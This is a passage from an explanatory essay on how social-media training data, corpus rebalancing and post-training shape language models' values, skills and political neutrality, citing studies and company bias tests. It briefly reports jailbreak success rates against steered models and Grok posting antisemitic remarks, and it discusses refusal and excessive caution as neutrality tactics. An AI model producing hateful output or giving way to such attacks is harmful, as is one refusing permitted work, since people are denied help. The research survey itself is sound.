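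Most people on X mainly read. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded what 1,023 American users saw and did over 24 hours in autumn 2024. Only 149 of them liked, reposted or replied to any of the posts the researchers analysed. They did so 961 times, and 6.8 per cent of those actions were replies. A corpus made from the replies would therefore contain the words of at most 65 of the 1,023 people. This figure leaves out any new posts the users wrote.

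People who post on social media differ from the general population, and they choose what to post about. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, cite earlier research showing that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and that novelty and strong emotion often drive posting. They studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about particular uses, such as programming, became less common over three years, even as more people used ChatGPT. The researchers' main explanation is that people stopped posting about uses that no longer surprised them, though some may have moved to more specialised forums. If this explanation is right, a model trained on the forum would get less text about a habit as the habit became more common.

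### What engagement ranking favours

Platforms also choose which posts people see, and most rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes likes, replies and time spent looking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how this ranking changed what people saw on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

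The ranked tweets were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. In a preprint of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), the difference was 0.47 standard deviations for anger and 0.24 for both partisanship and hostility. If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random recent one about 63 per cent of the time. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found that Twitter's ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

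Users in Milli and colleagues' study did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked. When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the tweets they saw were less angry and hostile, although the new order may have favoured tweets that users already agreed with.

To compare posts with people's values more directly, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about their values and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking amplified were slightly negatively correlated with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

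Replies may explain the mismatch. People's likes and reposts correlated fairly well with their stated values, but their replies hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the ranking then shows them more such posts. They say nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

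None of these studies looked at a training corpus, and ranking affects a corpus less directly than it affects a reader. A crawler that downloads a tweet stores it once, however many people saw it. Ranking can still affect what people write, because they reply to the posts they see and learn which kinds of post get attention. Ranking matters more if a developer selects posts by popularity. Selecting by likes would probably favour posts whose values the readers share, while selecting by replies would also bring in posts that people argued with.

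### Training on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what happens to a model that trains on popular posts. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental dullness that people blame on trivial online content. The researchers call their work a pilot study. From a million public tweets, most of them sent between 2021 and 2023, they built two training sets of about 1.2 million tokens each:

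- "junk" tweets, which were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total
- control tweets, which were longer than 100 tokens and had none.

The researchers continued pretraining four small post-trained models on each set, then briefly instruction-trained them so that they would answer questions again. In one test, ARC-Challenge, the models had to answer school science questions step by step. In another, a personality test, they chose what to do in everyday situations. The table shows the percentage of science questions answered correctly and the psychopathy score, where 100 is the most psychopathic.

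| Model | Science, before | Science, control tweets | Science, junk tweets | Psychopathy, before | Psychopathy, control tweets | Psychopathy, junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

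All four models did worse at science after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets. Llama's score fell with each increase in the share of junk, from 72.1 with no junk to 71.2 at 20 per cent, 69.3 at 50 per cent, 64.1 at 80 per cent and 57.2 at 100 per cent. This consistent decline makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Part of Llama's decline may come from learning to answer briefly after training on very short documents, rather than from losing knowledge. In one count, about three quarters of its wrong answers after junk training contained no reasoning. Asking Llama to correct its own reasoning raised its error rate, but feedback from a stronger model lowered it considerably. The stronger model also supplied some of the reasoning, so the improvement doesn't show how much Llama still knew.

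The personality results are much less consistent. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after junk tweets, but it also rose to 39.7, about half as large an increase, after control tweets, which were long and had no likes. The score did not rise steadily with the share of junk. It fell to 29.4 when half the tweets were junk, then jumped to 74.1 at 80 per cent. No other model showed a large rise, and both kinds of tweet nearly eliminated Qwen3's existing tendency towards psychopathy. Narcissism was somewhat more consistent, as three of the four models scored higher after junk tweets than after control tweets.

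The researchers also defined junk by content, using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to sort tweets into high-quality ones and junk such as conspiracy theories and clickbait. Llama's psychopathy score was 25.8 after training on the high-quality tweets and 46.1 after the junk, but only 9.3 after a mixture that was 80 per cent junk. Because the psychopathy scores don't rise steadily with the share of junk, they can't support a claim that bad posts gradually corrupt a model's character.

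Llama also became more likely to follow harmful instructions, by about as much after training on high-quality tweets as on junk. Its risk score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 61.4 before the experiment, 83.8 after high-quality tweets and 84.4 after junk. Earlier research has shown that further training on harmless text can weaken the safety habits a model learned in post-training, which may have happened here.

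### Short, popular or just different

In the main comparison, the junk tweets are both shorter and more popular than the control tweets. Xing and colleagues therefore ran further tests on Llama with tweets selected by length alone or popularity alone. The table gives the difference, in points, between the junk and control models.

| Tweets selected by | Science questions | Finding information in long texts | Harmful-instruction risk |
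|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Training on popular tweets hurt science performance more than training on short ones did, while training on short tweets hurt safety much more. Popularity therefore seems to matter in its own right. The training text doesn't include like counts, so the model can learn only from differences in how popular tweets are written. The researchers found that the short, popular tweets were more negative and somewhat angrier than the control tweets and used "I" more often. They didn't test the separate effects of length and popularity on personality, so it is unclear which accounts for Llama's psychopathy score.

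The control tweets were also unusual, because they were longer than 100 tokens and only 1.3 per cent of the tweets in the collection were that long. About one in seven control tweets was an exact copy of another, compared with one in twenty junk tweets, and many of the control tweets may have been automated. The experiment therefore compares two unusual kinds of tweet.

The results also depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes a model's parameters. At the usual rate, Llama's score for finding information in long texts was 18.7 points lower after training on junk tweets than after training on control tweets. At a tenth of that rate, the gap was 4.3 points. At ten times the usual rate, even the control tweets cut the score from 93.9 to 40.3.

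The original models had at most 8 billion parameters. In a later check on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, training on junk tweets reduced the science score from 57.8 to 52.7 when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning. But the researchers reported no control group for this model, so some of the drop may have come from training on tweets of any kind.

Ordinary pretraining would also dilute the tweets. A corpus of a trillion tokens is about 800,000 times as large as either set of tweets, and the tweets would be scattered among articles, manuals and books. The model could learn that tweets are short and angry without giving short, angry answers to science questions, because it would use the surrounding text to determine which kind of writing to continue. In this experiment, the final stage of training used only tweets, repeated three times. This is a reasonable test of what might happen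 if a company updated a finished model on a feed of popular posts, but a poor guide to the effect of a small share of social media in a large corpus.

Xing and colleagues found that the damage was hard to undo. They gave the junk-trained Llama ten times as many instruction examples, containing nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, but its science score stayed 17.3 points below the original model's. The control tweets had also lowered Llama's score by five points, so junk doesn't account for the whole gap. No independent group seems to have published a replication by October 2026.

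### Left-wing and right-wing posts

An earlier experiment varied the politics of the text instead of its popularity. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets and Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, to test the effect of respectable text. They then continued pretraining two models that were already old, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which predicts missing words), on the six sets.

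The researchers measured the models' politics with the political compass test, which asks whether people agree with 62 statements on subjects such as women's duties and corporate profits. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa can't write an answer, so the researchers had it fill in a missing word and compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "oppose".

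The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The clearest case was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news text. News moved the economic score slightly more than Reddit did, by 0.90 points against 0.61. The researchers suggest this difference arises because Reddit users argue mostly about social questions, while newspapers also cover the economy.

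Training for longer on more partisan text did not produce an extremist model. But text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 tended to move models further from the centre than older text from the same kinds of sources. The researchers take this as a sign that the models picked up the growing polarisation of the period.

The compass test is crude. Feng and colleagues acknowledge complaints about its vague statements, unclear scoring and libertarian bias, and it mainly covers Western disputes. An exact score of −3.03 therefore means little, but when a model's score on the same test changes sign after training on text with a known lean, that is good evidence that the text changed the model's answers.

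The researchers also checked whether the shift affected practical work. They trained the different versions of RoBERTa in the same way to detect hate speech and false political claims. The table gives scores out of 100.

| RoBERTa's added text | All hate speech | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people | Hate speech against men | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
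| None | 88.74 | – | – | – | 88.80 |
| Left-wing news | 88.75 | 89.93 | 86.22 | 85.63 | 88.61 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 88.78 | 89.84 | 85.13 | 86.20 | 87.84 |
| Right-wing news | 88.45 | 88.81 | 86.35 | 86.93 | 86.51 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.34 | 88.03 | 86.86 | 83.69 | 86.01 |

Overall, the models were almost equally good at detecting hate speech, but they made different mistakes. Those trained on left-wing text were one to two points better at detecting attacks on Black people. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-wing text made models better at detecting hatred of dominant groups, such as men and white people. The figures only partly support this, since the model trained on right-wing Reddit was the worst of the four at detecting attacks on men.

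The models' political bias also affected how they classified false claims. Those trained on left-wing text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with CNN and the *New York Times*, and those trained on right-wing text did the opposite. Combining the partisan models raised the score for detecting false claims to 90.88, higher than any single model achieved, presumably because each model caught some errors that the others missed because of their bias.

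### Adding 4chan on purpose

Even if hostile posts make a base model hostile, keeping them in the corpus might make the model better after post-training, which is the form nearly everyone now uses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. They treated 4chan as almost entirely toxic text and C4 as almost entirely clean.

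The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. Each version was trained on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4 text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of its corpus. They trained every mixture twice, with different random starting values. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minorities and disabled people, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a dataset of unfinished sentences that tend to provoke abuse. Software rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

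They also tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The main one was steering, which here meant pushing a model's activations away from the directions associated with toxic text. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of technique to shift models' moral answers. The last two columns below give the cross-entropy on ordinary web text, to show how much each treatment damaged the model's general ability to predict.

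| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean corpus | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean corpus | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Cross-entropy, clean corpus | Cross-entropy, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
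| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as one would expect from a faithful model. With every treatment in the table, even a simple request for respectful text, it was less toxic than the clean model. Training on example answers, which isn't in the table, made less difference, with ToxiGen scores of 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the model trained on 4chan.

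Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network usually has more concepts than independent directions to represent them, so some concepts have to overlap. In a tiny test network with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, the rarer a pattern was in the training data, the more it overlapped with the others. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity may overlap with unrelated concepts, and pushing against that direction would disturb them too.

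Results from the larger models give this some support. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations of each part of the network. On average, these were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than for the clean one. The model trained with 4chan data also had more parts that recognised toxicity especially well, and steering uses those parts.

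Strong steering of the 4chan model produced the most striking result, a ToxiGen score of 2.63, but it also raised the model's cross-entropy from 2.62 to 3.23, so the model would need 23 per cent more bits to compress ordinary web text. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which both left cross-entropy at nearly 2.9. The 4chan model scored much better on ToxiGen, 8.19 against 19.82, but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts, 14.28 against 13.33. Preference training gives stronger evidence, because the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean one on both sets of prompts at almost the same cross-entropy.

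With steering, toxicity fell as 4chan's share of the corpus rose to about 10 per cent, then started to increase again beyond that. The best share for a larger model could be very different. C4 is also unusually clean because of its blocklist, so a developer whose corpus already contains a lot of abuse may gain nothing by adding more.

Relying on later treatment is risky, since anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the steering and get the more toxic version back. The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. Without steering, over 80 per cent of the attacks worked on the 4chan model and 80 per cent on the clean one. With steering, 38.5 per cent worked on the 4chan model and 46 per cent on the clean one, a gap that could be chance with only 200 prompts.

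The same mechanism may explain why stories of badly behaved AI did no lasting harm in Tice and colleagues' experiment. A model may need examples of bad behaviour to form an idea of it that is clear enough for post-training to work on.

### Values and skills

Social media text can change a model's skills without changing its values in any consistent way, and it can change a model's values with little effect on its skills. Popular tweets made all four models worse at science, but made only one of them look much more psychopathic. Left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa across the centre of the political scale and left its overall score for detecting hate speech almost unchanged. So a developer can't infer from skill tests whether a model's values have changed.

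Hate-speech detection involves value judgments, even though each answer is marked right or wrong against a label. Someone had to decide what counts as hateful, and someone has to decide whether missing an insult to one group matters as much as missing an insult to another. Two detectors with the same overall score can treat those groups differently, and that score is no basis for choosing between them.

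Recognising something is different from favouring it, as with the moral directions that Yu and colleagues found. Pretraining on 4chan made the model better at recognising abuse and more likely to write it, and later treatment suppressed the tendency to write it. The pretraining made the base model less even-handed towards the groups that 4chan's users abuse, but it also made an assistant built from that model easier to control.

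Xing and colleagues recommend screening social media posts by popularity before continual pretraining. That might protect a model's reasoning, but it would leave any political lean among the less popular posts in place, and most of those posts would still come from the most active users. Removing hostile posts would make the base model more pleasant, but if the 4chan result holds for larger models, removing all of them could make the finished assistant harder to correct.

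## Whether neutrality can be produced on purpose

A developer who wants a neutral model can change the mixture of views in the corpus, write chosen values into the corpus, or correct the model in post-training. None of these methods achieves all four kinds of neutrality.

| Repair | Neutral objective | Faithful model | Representative corpus | Even-handed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the corpus | Yes | Yes, to the new corpus | Only if the proportions match a stated population | Roughly, if every side gets an equal share |
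| Writing in chosen values | Yes | Yes, to the new corpus | No | Only if the chosen values call for it |
| Post-training | Usually no | No | Corpus unchanged | Partly, on the questions developers test |

The first two repairs keep the loss formula, so pretraining stays neutral in the narrowest sense. Post-training on preferences or rewards replaces the formula with a score for how good an answer is, and somebody has to decide which answers are good.

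### Three ways to balance one question

Rebalancing needs target proportions. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, for example, 37 per cent of American adults said genetically modified food was generally safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of the scientists surveyed. Opinion may have changed since, but the gap is wide enough to show how much the result of rebalancing depends on whose views set the target.

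Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 documents that take a position, and 300 of them call the food safe. The table counts everyone who didn't call it safe as the other side. The third column gives the weight each "safe" document needs, relative to each of the others, to reach the target. The last column assumes a faithful model and uses the temperature formula from earlier.

| Target | "Safe" share of corpus (%) | Weight of a "safe" document | "Safe" answers at temperature 0.5 (%) |
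|---|---|---|---|
| None (the crawl as found) | 30 | 1 | 16 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 2.3 | 50 |
| Share of American adults | 37 | 1.4 | 26 |
| Share of scientists | 88 | 17.1 | 98 |

Only the adults' share makes the corpus representative of the public, and only for one country in one year. Equal shares come closest to even-handed output, but their size depends on how many positions the developer lists. If the developer counts "it depends on the product" as a third position, the share for "safe" falls from a half to a third. The scientists' share has the best claim to accuracy on whether the food harms people. Scientists have much less authority on whether shops should label the food or companies should patent seeds, because those questions are about what people want.

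So a developer has to decide first whether a question is about facts or values, and people disagree about that too.

The larger weights also cause practical problems. To reach 88 per cent by deletion, the developer would keep only 41 of the 700 documents on the other side. Repeating each "safe" document 17 times would make the model more likely to memorise it, without adding any new arguments. A language model could write extra documents, but they would reflect that model's habits and opinions. Changing the balance on one question also shifts it on others, because sites that call modified food safe probably share views on pesticides and farm subsidies.

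### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, proposed a far more drastic fix in June 2025. He wrote on X that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in the training.

The idea is partly reasonable, because the web is full of errors and pretraining does not remove an error merely because it is false, as Krestnikov's experiments with a shared false rule showed. But a rewriter has to know which statements are errors. On a disputed question, Grok would rewrite every document according to its existing leanings or xAI's instructions. Rewriting could also remove the clues that let a model distinguish one writer's slant from another's. If Grok rewrote both editors' articles on the civil war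 in a single voice, the new model could not learn that only one side used the word "insurgents".

In early July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks on X and praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed instructions that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, also attribute the episode to user-generated content that shifted Grok's persona. On either explanation, the cause was not a rewritten corpus, so the episode did not test the plan. It does show how quickly an attempt to remove one slant can introduce another.

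Users of Grok 4, released the same month, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering contested questions. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, partly by adapting Wikipedia articles. xAI does not seem to have published a rewritten training corpus, or compared a model trained on one with a model trained on the original text, so outsiders cannot judge whether the plan would work.

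### Raising a model with chosen values

Some researchers want developers to stop aiming for a neutral corpus and choose its values openly. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training is too late to instil values, because by then a model has acquired most of its skills and any values implicit in its training text. They propose rewriting the corpus as the experience of a single narrator. *Moby Dick* would begin with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", and a lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. Simple material would come before difficult ethical cases. They expect knowledge and values learned together to be hard to separate later.

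The essay has no experiments. Minder and colleagues, who include three of its authors, tested part of the idea in August 2026 with Synthetic Persona Pretraining, the method of adding short first-person comments to about a tenth of a corpus. It works as follows:

1. A classifier rates each document for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Every document that scores 3 or more gets a comment, and so does a random sample of harmless text of the same total length.
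2. A language model reads the document up to a random point, along with a constitution, which is a written list of principles. It then writes a comment of about 53 tokens that judges what it has read and may cite an article of the constitution.
3. The researchers insert the comment at that point, after a marker for the assistant, and pretrain on the documents and comments together.
4. In post-training, the model learns from 300,000 conversations whose answers follow the same constitution in the same voice.

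On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, models with 3 billion parameters that saw the comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than models with ordinary pretraining. They chose it about 19 points less often than models that saw the comments only near the end. For models with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much text, the differences were only about 2 and 4 points. The effect may therefore grow with scale, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

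A further test supports the idea that the values came from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. On average over five articles, the model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited the article 21 per cent as often as it normally did, while the ordinary model never cited it.

The wording of the comments mattered too. Third-person comments and plain summaries hardly improved the smaller models' obedience to the constitution.

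The method gives weaker protection against deliberate attacks. After further training on chemistry lessons, every version became easier to trick into harmful answers. The success rate of one kind of attack rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing a small number of safety examples into the lessons brought it back to about 2 per cent. Minder and colleagues measured values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Nobody knows yet whether the results hold for large commercial models, or after long training with rewards.

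### The objection that this gives up on neutrality

Under both proposals, the model's output is no longer even-handed wherever the chosen values favour one side. Across all the dilemmas, the models trained on the comments throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest. In a case like the faked drug trial, that ranking favours reporting the fraud, even if patients then lose the drug. Many people would agree, but someone who put the patients first could call the ranking biased. Testing whether a model obeys the constitution can't settle that disagreement, because the constitution is the test's standard.

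Aydin and colleagues accept that their method requires a commitment to values from the start. They answer that an ordinary base model isn't neutral either, and compare it to a loose gun that might fire in any direction. This is fair, since a base model already has a default voice that nobody chose. But a deliberate choice isn't necessarily an improvement, and a developer isn't necessarily the right person to make it. If the method works, mistakes will also be harder to correct, because bad values will be hard to remove too.

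Critics can read a published constitution and argue about particular articles, which they can't do with an inherited slant. Aydin and colleagues give up some of this advantage when they suggest that a formal list of values may be unnecessary. They would instead have an existing assistant rewrite the corpus and pass on its values through the text. Technically, that is close to Musk's plan. The main difference is that they say the resulting corpus would contain values, while Musk described his as free of errors.

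Developers could also train values into a model without announcing them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents intended to increase its compassion for animals. The documents presented attention to animal welfare as something that competent institutions do and that improves results, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message.

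The comparison is uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. So a developer can add a value near the end of training with little effort and almost invisibly, but making it last takes more work.

### What post-training leaves in place

Nearly every commercial assistant relies on the third repair, post-training. It can change a model's output about a group when the group is named, but it may leave less obvious associations unchanged.

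The standard test for such associations comes from sociolinguistics. In 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded bilingual speakers reading the same passage in English and in French. Listeners judged each voice without being told that they would hear each person twice. Since the content and the speakers were the same, any difference in the judgements had to come from attitudes to the two language groups. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method for language models, using written African American English and standard American English. They found the strongest covert prejudice in models that had gone through preference training.

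Those were finished models that differed in many ways, so the comparison couldn't show what preference training had done. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the training themselves. They took the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, applied three kinds of preference training, and measured the associations before and after. For each tweet, they made a prompt of the form "He says '…'. He is", once in each dialect, and recorded the probability of words such as "lazy" or "brilliant". The association score for a trait t is

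q(t) = average of ln [p(t | African American English) / p(t | standard English)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the first version of a tweet and 0.001 after the second, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero for every trait would mean that dialect made no difference.

Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed that pattern much. Different preference data and a second base model, Mistral, gave similar results. With tweets that didn't match in meaning, nearly every model linked African American English to less prestigious jobs. Associations with words such as "Black" and "White" shifted more, though those measurements were less precise because there are few such words to test.

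Barnhart and colleagues' conclusion that current methods are inadequate for reducing covert bias is a little too general. Most of their training used a dataset about being helpful and harmless, which provided little training signal about how to judge dialects. They translated some of that data into African American English, and the bias persisted, but they didn't reward the model for treating the two dialects alike. The experiment shows that training for general good behaviour doesn't fix this problem, but leaves open whether targeted training would.

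A model with the ideal score of zero would also have been made unfaithful to its corpus on purpose. If people in the corpus describe speakers of one dialect more harshly than others, faithful predictions would reproduce that harshness. Anyone who wants the model to judge applicants fairly should accept the loss of faithfulness.

Post-training may also reduce the range of opinions a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 models 150,000 queries each and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models' answers differed more from those of the closest country than any two countries' answers differed from each other. About half of the 21 models studied in most detail also gave less varied answers than the people of any single country.

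The researchers attribute the narrow range to post-training, but they didn't compare the models with their corpora. Some of the narrowness is also expected, because each model resembles one person answering repeatedly more than a nation of different people. The models' distance from every country is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that these assistants don't represent any national population, whatever the balance of their training text.

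### Approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be politically neutral but that developers should still try to get close. They say neutrality is impossible because it rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares, because a moderate answer is also a political position, and because declining to act favours whichever side is already stronger.

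These reasons rule out different kinds of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and regarded neutrality of effect as impossible. The argument about inaction concerns effects. A developer can't prevent an answer from helping one party more than the other, but can still avoid trying to help either. Similarly, a commitment to tolerance may rule out neutrality between tolerance and persecution, but not between two tax plans. The arguments are therefore strong against complete neutrality, but weaker against neutrality between specified sides on a specified question.

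Fisher and colleagues partly accept this, since they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Applies to | Technique | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refuse to answer | Withholds information that people may need |
| One answer | Give related facts instead of answering | Can frustrate users, and the facts can look like an endorsement |
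| One answer | Present every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Take a side, but label the slant | The answer can still persuade |
| One model | Treat all users and comparable topics alike | Prevents useful personal advice |
| One model | Mirror each user's own leaning | Reinforces what users already believe |
| One model | Publish the model's leanings | Users may be swayed despite knowing them |
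| All models | Offer models with different leanings | Answers conflict, and some models may be unsafe |

They also tested several models from 2024 and early 2025 to see which of the first four techniques each one used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took a side without declaring it about 21 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and its classifications matched those of human checkers only 75 per cent of the time.

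The researchers turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that a good model should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8 per cent of the time, which the researchers treated as excessive caution. Someone who thinks those rights are open to dispute would call the same answers neutral. Approximating neutrality therefore still requires deciding which questions are settled, just as editing a corpus to a 50/50 balance requires deciding which questions are disputed.

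### How two companies measure political bias

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published measures that tested different things. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 American topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally liberal through neutral to emotionally conservative. Another OpenAI model scores each answer for bias from 0 to 1, based on whether it dismisses the user's view, inflames it, presents political opinions as the tested model's own, covers one side selectively or refuses without good reason.

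The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Emotional liberal questions made answers less balanced than emotional conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. But most people aren't asking about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand concerned a political dispute, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that one in ten political answers was biased.

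Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of Republican health policy and the other for one in favour of Democratic health policy. Another model checked whether both got equally helpful answers. Some models had their system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation, and others had none.

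| Model | Even-handed pairs (%) | System prompt included |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | No |
| Grok 4 | 96 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | Yes |

Claude was instructed to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's ranking below Claude is weak evidence. The judge was also a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-5 judged the same pairs, the two models agreed 92 per cent of the time, while human judges in a similar test agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. But two models can agree because they share a slant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a polite, neutral reply that hadn't done what the user asked.

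A model would do well on Anthropic's main measure of even-handedness if it wrote an equally fierce party speech for either side. OpenAI tests for balance within a single answer, unless the user has asked for one side. Both are sensible definitions, but both cause problems when the evidence strongly favors one side. Equal treatment could then mean supplying equally strong evidence for a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one. OpenAI avoids this by requiring balance only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, but someone has to decide which questions qualify.

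Neither measure shows whether a model represents public opinion. Anthropic gave all 150 of its topics equal weight and notes that an ideal test might weight them by how much they currently matter to the public. In work described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors asked the public directly. They found that users overwhelmingly saw popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. Seeming neutral may be what makes people trust a model, but people differ in what they see as neutral, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who is mistaken.

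### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has tried to require neutrality through its purchases. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, President Trump (2025) told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

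The best argument for the order is that governments may set standards for what they buy, and citizens of every party have to deal with the agencies that use these models. The order also responds to real failures, including a model it cites that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings in the images it made.

The main problem with the order is that it defines neutrality partly by naming one side's ideas. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts associated with DEI, but names no conservative dogma. If a model summarised research on unconscious bias in hiring, some readers might think it was reporting evidence and others that it was promoting a dogma.

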